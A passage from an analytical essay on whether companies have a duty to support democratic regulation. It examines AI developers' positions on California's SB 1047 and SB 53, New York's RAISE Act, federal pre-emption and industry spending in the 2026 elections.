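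Berkey finds this conception of democracy plausible and thinks it has "quite radical implications" for companies. His main reservation is that firms may justifiably break unjust laws more often than Ron and Singer allow. Néron doubts that companies can police themselves. He argues that some are actively anti-democratic, not merely thoughtless, and that their structure and incentives may prevent them from recognising their obligations. He also asks whether a firm that silences its workers can be trusted in public debate.

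Néron's doubts apply mostly to the duty to reflect, because outsiders can tell whether a company published its testimony but not whether its directors have thought about democracy. His doubts also count against any duty of support that leaves each company to decide how much influence is too much.

### Taking guidance from the public

Some writers have tried to make companies' political role more democratic rather than reduce it. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argued in 2007 and 2011 that firms should help fill gaps in global regulation where states have failed. They drew on Jürgen Habermas's idea of deliberative democracy, in which people may revise their preferences as they exchange reasons. On this view, a company gains legitimacy by working out its policies in discussion with the people they affect.

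Their leading example was the Forest Stewardship Council, through which companies and others set voluntary standards for managing forests. Lyon objects that this is not public policy, because no government takes part, and that companies may join such a body to lower its standards. His objection matters for the switch law because a voluntary scheme that the manufacturers negotiated with campaigners would bind only those who joined.

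Bennett accepts most of Heath's theory but thinks it leaves managers too many choices. For example, if a soft drinks company with market power sets a high price, it helps customers who are trying to drink less but harms those who are happy with how much they drink. Managers cannot use efficiency to decide whose interests come first. Bennett wants them to look for the answer in democratic processes, as an audience rather than as advocates for the company.

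They can look to the law or to public debate. A legislature reaches a single decision but rarely addresses a particular company's choices, whereas public debate often does but seldom ends in agreement. Bennett's example is a campaign that Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, began in 2015 against the price of a pneumonia vaccine that only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made. Jordan was too rich to qualify for the reduced price available to poor countries but could not afford to vaccinate all its children, including Syrian refugees. The companies eventually agreed to sell the vaccine to humanitarian organisations at the lowest global price. Bennett concedes that they seem to have given in to pressure more than they welcomed guidance.

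Bennett's approach suggests that a company should follow public judgement on a proposed law instead of leading it. So if fire services, victims' groups and independent engineers all want the switch, and nearly all the opposition comes from manufacturers, the heater company should support it. Bennett warns that companies have often made the public seem divided by funding groups that pose as grassroots movements. He also points out that the absence of a law does not show that legislators approve of a practice, since they may have expected too much resistance to act. He thinks businesses should often help governments solve social problems instead of trying to solve them alone.

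This method fails when the public does not know about the danger. Nobody will demand a switch if only the manufacturer knows how often its heaters catch fire. The company has to publish what it knows before it can take guidance from anyone.

### Support without election money

A duty of support might avoid the democratic objection if it required only public evidence and open endorsement. The heater company would publish its fire records, testify in open session and state that it favours the law. It would give nothing to candidates and buy no advertising. Lyon reports that spending on American elections by groups other than the candidates' campaigns rose from about $500 million in the 2010 election cycle to $3.3 billion in 2020. A duty requiring every company to add to this total would be very hard to reconcile with political equality.

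Publishing evidence raises few such difficulties. It helps citizens who disagree with the company as well as those who agree, provided the company publishes everything relevant, not just the records that favour its position. In May 2026, Iwan Alijew and Benedikt Kapteina extended Ron and Singer's theory in this direction. According to the summary of their article in TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), companies may have positive duties to support the conditions of democratic debate, such as reliable information, but not to set political goals. Publishing fire records would seem to qualify, but endorsing the switch law probably would not.

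That line may be too strict, because an endorsement can itself be evidence. When a manufacturer says it could live with the law, legislators get more convincing evidence about the cost than any engineer's estimate could give them. If the company's trade association is claiming that the whole industry would suffer, the endorsement also corrects a statement made partly in the company's name. The company is then mostly withdrawing from opposition it had been funding, rather than adding a new voice to the debate.

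Some inequality would remain, since a committee is more likely to invite a large manufacturer than a tenant. But if the company testifies in public, the tenant can at least read what it said and reply. A company that relies on this defence should therefore avoid private meetings or publish what it said in them.

The restriction would sometimes prevent a good law from passing. If opponents finance candidates and supporters only testify, the opponents may win, as the heater maker usually did against the charity. Companies on both sides of a dispute use this argument to justify spending more, and AI companies' election spending, described below, tests it. A company may have a plausible case for matching an opponent's spending in an emergency, but that would at most make the spending permissible. If every company that believed in its cause had a duty to match its opponents, each side would have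 to raise its spending whenever the other did, and people with no money to spend would have even less say.

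## AI developers' calls for regulation and their first tests, 2019 to 2024

The leading AI developers told governments in 2023 that they wanted to be regulated. Baumol's manager expected to lose customers to a cheaper polluter, and the developers similarly argued that a careful company would fall behind in the race to develop AI. But when lawmakers in Europe and California proposed binding rules, most of these companies tried to narrow or stop them.

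### Why competing developers might want common rules

The idea that AI developers face a collective action problem over safety owes much to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They observed that customers, courts and regulators give most companies reasons to make their products safe, and argued that these reasons are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may not understand it well. The harm may fall on people who never used the model, and may be too large for the company or its insurer to pay for.

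Competition makes this worse. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each wants to finish first. If one cuts its safety testing to move faster, it improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut theirs too. They may finish in the same order, but with more dangerous systems. The argument depends on finishing first being an advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better, for example by copying the leader's research.

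They then worked out when a company would choose to be careful without knowing what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival being careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. Being careful is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

A company is therefore more likely to be careful if *p*, *a* or *b* rises, or if *c* or *d* falls. The table applies the formula to the assurance game described earlier, in which a firm wants to do whatever its rival does.

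| Change to the game | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Trust needed (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 2, 1 | 50% |
| Being careful together pays more | 4, 0, 2, 1 | 33% |
| Being careful alone costs less | 3, 0.5, 2, 1 | 33% |
| Being fast alone pays less | 3, 0, 1, 1 | 33% |
| Being fast together pays less | 3, 0, 2, 0.5 | 33% |

A penalty of 0.5 on fast companies reduces both *c* and *d*, and lowers the required trust to 25%. Askell and colleagues gave regulation this role, and thought that it helps explain, along with liability and market pressure, why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. But they warned that regulators might understand the technology poorly, that bad rules could increase the danger, and that companies could move to countries with looser rules.

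They also hoped that companies would cooperate without a law. One model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. It has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that fall short.

Askell and colleagues described an incentive for companies to cooperate but did not argue that they had a duty to support regulation. They thought companies should invest in cooperation to the extent that it would help them share in the gains. By that reasoning, a company could leave lobbying for regulation to its rivals.

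### Asking for rules in Washington, and for narrower ones in Brussels

Microsoft had called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, but AI companies' requests drew much more attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the most powerful models through safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, although Philip Morris had campaigned for a tobacco law two decades earlier.

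Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that July about the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons. The company later told California legislators that it did not think the private sector had "adequate incentives" to manage such risks. Google also favoured regulation, but by existing agencies in their own fields rather than by a single new regulator.

The European Commission had already proposed a bill, the AI Act, in April 2021, with strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers then considered how to treat general-purpose models, which customers can use for many purposes. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that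 used a model for high-risk purposes, not on those that built it. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can reasonably want strict rules for dangerous models and light ones for the rest. Altman wanted licences for models more capable than GPT-3, which dated from 2020. But the European proposal to put most of the responsibility on customers is hard to reconcile with the 2019 argument, because customers usually know less about a model's dangers than its developer does. The Senate testimony also carried much less risk for OpenAI, because no licensing bill was close to passing.

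The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that someone could use to copy a model. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

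Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if it had published enough evidence that it was keeping that part of its promise.

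The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies scored by far the lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have guarded their models. They had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and describing security measures can help thieves. Some hardly developed models at all. The scores are also poor evidence of what the commitments achieved, because a company may have earned points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues considered the lack of any way to check compliance a basic flaw. In the formula above, a promise does little to raise a rival's trust if the rival cannot see whether the company is keeping it.

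OpenAI used the voluntary commitments to argue against legislation in August 2024, when it opposed a California bill and listed them among the federal efforts already under way. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues had found that such programmes reduce demand for stricter rules.

### What California's SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The passed version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

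Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with secrets removed. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation.

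The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. These sums are small for a company expecting billions in revenue, so most of the deterrence would have come from damages and court orders.

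The bill was close to the common rule advocated in the 2019 argument. It bound every developer above the threshold, and its definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based. It also let developers write their own safety plans, so in part it required all of them to do what several already did voluntarily.

### How the companies responded

A coalition of trade associations led by the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), opposed the bill in March, arguing that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, campaigned against the bill. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

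Google and Meta then objected in their own names. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage developers from releasing models, as Meta did, for anyone to download and modify. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes Meta accusing legislators of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

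Meta's concern about downloadable models was reasonable. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but the developer still had to consider what others might do with a modified copy. It could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The bill would therefore have burdened Meta more than companies that kept their models on their own computers. The complaint about missing standards is less convincing, because Meta had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test for many of the same dangers.

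Some of the opposition was misleading. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill's perjury provision at that stage applied to lying to the state about a model's design or testing, not to failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener also recalled that before California passed a privacy law in 2018, technology companies had predicted an exodus from the state that never came.

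In its July letter, Anthropic asked for a bill that relied mainly on making developers pay for catastrophes rather than on prescribing how to prevent them. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a new board and an existing agency received some of its powers |
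| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Penalties narrowed, but court orders still available for any violation |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Included |
| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |
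| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors kept in |

Anthropic's main request has a weakness that the 2019 paper had pointed out. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages may not make it careful enough about a very large disaster. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. A $500 million safety measure that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Anthropic's proposal did allow the state to act before a disaster if the risk was imminent, though by then it might be too late to do much.

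On 21 August, after legislators had amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill probably imposed "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". That was useful evidence on a disputed question, and it came from a company that would have to comply. Anthropic also had less to lose than some rivals, because it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. Its qualified support, like Alcoa's support for the climate bill, is consistent with both commercial interest and conscience.

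OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition on the same day, after several months of discussions with Wiener's staff. It wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was only a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI objected to state agencies overseeing matters of national security but said almost nothing against the safety requirements.

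Preferring federal law is a good reason to oppose a state bill if a comparable federal bill is likely to pass. The federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would have backed a government AI safety institute, given researchers access to computing, and paid for AI education. None would have required a developer to make its models safe. Anthropic also thought federal regulation would be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. If OpenAI still wanted the licensing agency that Altman had described to senators, it could have asked Congress to create it and supported SB 1047 in the meantime.

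The table places the four companies on the scale from opposition to support as the bill progressed.

| Stage in 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State senate, to May | No public position | No public position | Opposition through trade associations | Opposition through trade associations |
| Assembly committees, June to mid-August | Conditional support, but not for the current text | No public position, with private discussions | Opposition | Opposition |
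| After the August amendments | Qualified support | Opposition | Opposition | Opposition |
| Governor's decision, September | Qualified support, without an endorsement | Opposition | Opposition, with CCIA seeking a veto | Opposition, with CCIA seeking a veto |

Until August, OpenAI had taken no public position on the bill. Its private discussions may have improved the bill, but voters had no way to know.

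Some employees disagreed with their companies. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, a report by Axios (2024), described a September statement that called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for severe harms. Its signatories included the head of legal affairs at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had also backed the bill. The statement weakens the claim that the requirements were unworkable, though it cannot show that this bill was the best way to impose them. Independent experts disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, but Fei-Fei Li, another leading researcher, opposed it. A company could therefore believe in good faith that the bill was unjustified, and the duty of non-opposition would not have required such a company to stay quiet. This defence fits Meta, which objected to what the bill required,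 better than OpenAI, which mostly objected to who would enforce it.

### The governor's veto

After the legislature passed SB 1047, a business coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it and offered to support an executive order or a different bill the following year (CCIA, *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

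These reasons differ from the companies' main arguments. Opponents had said that the bill would hurt startups, but extending it to smaller models would have affected many more of them. Newsom also disagreed with leaving the matter to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. The message therefore does not show that lobbying caused the veto, but it does not rule this out either. A governor may give the most respectable of several reasons, and Newsom did stress that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

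Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report helped shape a narrower law in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047. This criticism was harsher than its letter of August 2024, in which it praised the amended SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to companies.

### Evidence on industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* to look for patterns beyond the single case of SB 1047. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

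Experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions seem normal, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy by companies and their trade associations came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. The industry's prestige, which can make officials defer to it, and its influence on the media each came up in seven. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics.

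The counts reflect what these experts noticed or feared, not how often each kind of influence occurs or whether it has changed a law. Advocacy is easier to notice because it involves letters and meetings, while officials who defer to a company's prestige may not realise they are doing it. With only seventeen people, the difference between ten mentions and nine is not meaningful. There is also no archive comparable to Philip Morris's internal documents to show why AI developers lobbied.

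The experts' main fear differs from Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. The opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with this claim but is a weak test of it. The bill exempted small developers and imposed its costs on large ones, so it did little to protect established companies from newcomers. Altman's proposed licences might have protected them much more, but Congress did not vote on a licensing scheme in 2023 or 2024.

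## State AI safety laws, federal pre-emption and election money, 2025 to 2026

Congress again passed no law on frontier model safety in 2025, so the states acted first. California enacted a narrower successor to SB 1047, and New York followed with its own law. Developers, their executives and their investors then put large sums into the 2026 elections, partly to influence whether Congress would override such laws.

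### California's SB 53

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose their safety practices, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether they were doing enough. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the approach as "very light-touch". The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

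A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must follow that framework and publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill also protects certain employees who report dangers.

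Nothing in the bill says how good a framework has to be. A developer could publish a thin one, although its rivals and customers would then see how thin it was. In the assurance game described earlier, this kind of openness could be enough to make both firms safe. In the prisoner's dilemma it would not be, and the size of the penalty would matter. The committee's analysis lists how legislators narrowed the bill to meet opposition:

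| Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Main duties start at $100 million of revenue | Main duties start at $500 million |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| Attorney general can change which developers the law covers | A state department can only recommend changes |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | No protection for contractors |
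| Public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally | Confidential summaries for the state |

If a developer earned $10 million by skipping a promised test, the old maximum fine for one violation would have taken all of it, while the new maximum would take $1 million.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the final amendments. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. The final text contained two provisions Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 without success: the 15-day reporting period and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules. Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

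Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill a year earlier, so Anthropic was probably supporting the best law available. The audits are a harder case, because Anthropic might have helped to keep them by endorsing the bill before legislators dropped them. Anthropic also gave up fairly little by supporting the bill, since even its sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily.

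*SB 53* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists no AI developer among the bill's eight registered opponents. All are industry or business associations, including CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, to which Google and Meta belong. The Assembly committee recorded these three as "oppose unless amended" and noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. Google and Meta had fought SB 1047 in their own names, so leaving SB 53 to an association was milder opposition. They still share responsibility for it unless they told legislators that CCIA did not speak for them.

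In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill partly met this request by letting a state office designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions. A company can ask to avoid duplicate rules without breaching a duty not to oppose regulation if the substitute is as strict, but a voluntary agreement with an agency may be less strict.

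California's senate approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 and the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states. Anthropic published its compliance plan that December, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

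### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It required the largest developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

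Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result while calling for a federal law. The AI Alliance, a technology group whose members include Meta, had told New York lawmakers that the original bill was unworkable.

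OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it was a state bill, so welcoming the RAISE Act, also a state bill, was a real change. The company did so once the Act was certain to become law, but support at that stage can still help protect a law from repeal or federal pre-emption.

### Pre-emption with and without a replacement

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, noted that SB 53 could serve as a template for other states unless the federal government pre-empted it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *AI Money Watch Tracks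 Big Tech Super PAC*, a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, later described Trump and congressional leaders as "once again trying" to bar states from enforcing such laws.

The developers disagreed about pre-emption. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws through a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Amodei argued in the New York Times that June that a ten-year ban on such laws was "far too blunt an instrument" while no federal standard existed.

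A national rule would cover every American developer and spare companies from following 50 different versions, but pre-emption provides one only if Congress replaces the state laws it blocks. Suppose a good federal law would be worth 10 to the public, the existing state laws are worth 6, and having neither is worth 0. Blocking the state laws first and hoping Congress acts later makes sense only if the chance of a good federal law is above 60%. A bill that blocked the state laws and enacted the federal law together would avoid that risk. A company that sincerely prefers federal regulation therefore has little reason to back a ban on state laws without a federal replacement.

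The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is an attempt at federal legislation on frontier AI that includes pre-emption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected the next Congress to pass a stronger bill that would set strict safety standards, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and pre-empt less state law. He thought this could happen in the first few months of 2027, though the president would have to sign it. The present Congress ends in early January, so its unfinished bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

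Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), that AI will top the new Congress's agenda. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver these rules. Hashim expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to avoid upsetting Congress. That would fit Kennard's model and DuPont's history, in which companies came round to regulation when it already looked likely.

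### The two election networks

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Some went to nonprofits that need not name their donors. Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025 with plans to work first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, as Fortune (2025) reported. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it.

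| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together by March 2026 | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm |
| Funds the network said it had raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
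| Competitive general-election races | Lost all three | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

The fundraising claims come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) collects the federal filings that list the Brockmans' gifts. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) gives Anthropic's total and the election results.

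Official filings show less money than the networks announced. According to the tracker on Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's site, Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million. The rest of the announced $140 million may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, or been pledges. Voters can't tell which, and Ron and Singer regard this kind of secrecy as corruption.

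Totals for the whole industry also vary. Gage, using Transformer's figures to 6 November, counts $72.3 million of super PAC spending on federal races. Of this, $27.9 million came from the side favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from the side favouring safeguards, which includes groups funded by unions and Democratic donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites White's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations, rather than spending, at more than $180 million from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals.

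Brockman gave his own money, so his donation alone did not put OpenAI in breach of the duty of non-opposition. But few voters or legislators will separate a company from its president when the cause is that company's regulation. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by stating publicly where it disagrees with Leading the Future. According to Stan, Sam Altman complained in October about the results of AI money in politics, saying it was clearly not working.

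Anthropic gave as a company, and Amodei also gave $1 million personally. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition separates the company from the campaigns less than it seems to, because the gift can free other money for elections. Suppose a group has $40 million from one donor for policy work and $40 million from others for any purpose. It can spend all of the second sum on candidates, whereas without the first gift it would have had to divide that sum between candidates and policy work.

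### What the money achieved

The most expensive fight was over Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York City. Stan puts the two networks' spending on his June 2026 Democratic primary at about $23 million, and Sledge puts it at $21.3 million. Bores lost, and Leading the Future could claim to have punished him for a law it disliked. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose such laws.

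In Zingales's terms, much of this spending cancelled out. Under the earlier simple model, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money, Bores's supporters would have had about a 65% chance. One defeat does not disprove the model, but voters also choose candidates for reasons other than money.

Democrats then won the election in a landslide. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, and its candidates also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. Most of its winners held safe seats. Public First backed Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress. Hashim wrote that the safety groups "won big", but most Republicans whom either network supported lost. Gage notes that all 11 candidates targeted by two other groups, which opposed the industry's allies, also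 lost, but most were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. These results cannot show that voters rewarded candidates for supporting AI regulation.

Big donors did much better in California's state elections, which matter more for laws like SB 53. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats. Another committee, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Almost all the candidates the two committees favoured won. In one district, outside groups spent $9.2 million opposing the labour leader Ada Briceño and supporting her rival, while two card rooms spent $500,000 to help her. Briceño blames the money for her defeat.

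These victories also need some discounting, because KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) attributes most of them to the decision to back Democrats in safe districts. Larsen also funded a group allied with Public First, so the $24 million was not simply a campaign against AI safety rules. The purpose of the Meta and Google money is clearer. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that technology companies wanted to push back against a growing number of state regulations, and that Meta had spent a record sum on lobbying in California the year before.

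The evidence is mixed on whether companies that want regulation must match their opponents' spending or lose. In congressional races, public hostility to the industry seems to have limited what Leading the Future could do. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending before late October had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In California's legislative races, where fewer voters follow the candidates, a large imbalance of money may have mattered more. The case for matching is therefore strongest in obscure races, and even there a company could first try to publicise who is paying for the other side.

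*The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists AI company influence among 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers this influence reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The midterms fit that view, since a well-funded campaign for light regulation ended with a Congress more likely to regulate. But a company's temporary influence can still do lasting harm if it delays a rule until after the danger has arrived.

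### Voluntary commitments again

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

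Agreeing to have auditors is a notable concession, because California's legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 a year earlier to satisfy the bill's opponents. The six companies have now agreed to have auditors more than three years before the removed provision would have required them. Audits under the two schemes might differ greatly, but a company that has hired an auditor would have difficulty arguing to Congress that auditing is impossible.

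Signing a commitment is not in itself support for regulation, because a commitment imposes no duty on companies that did not sign and no penalty on those that break it. Auditors could help each company trust its rivals, but trust alone is enough to secure cooperation only in an assurance game. Most of the leading American developers have joined the accord, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduce demand for stricter rules most when a whole industry joins.

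A signatory's next steps will show whether it is using the accord as a substitute for law. OpenAI cited its 2023 commitments as a reason to reject SB 1047. A company that wanted the accord to lead to legislation could give Congress its auditor's findings and ask for a law requiring the same audits of every developer. It could also make its promise partly binding now by writing the audits into its published framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that skipped the audits would risk a fine. It could later remove them from the framework, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

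WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, and it suggests that companies take some risk when they ignore their public promises. It may also lead them to promise less. A law avoids this problem because a company cannot escape it by making only vague promises.

The table compares what the four companies did. All of them accepted the voluntary commitments, but only Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

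| Company | SB 53 | Money in the 2026 elections | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
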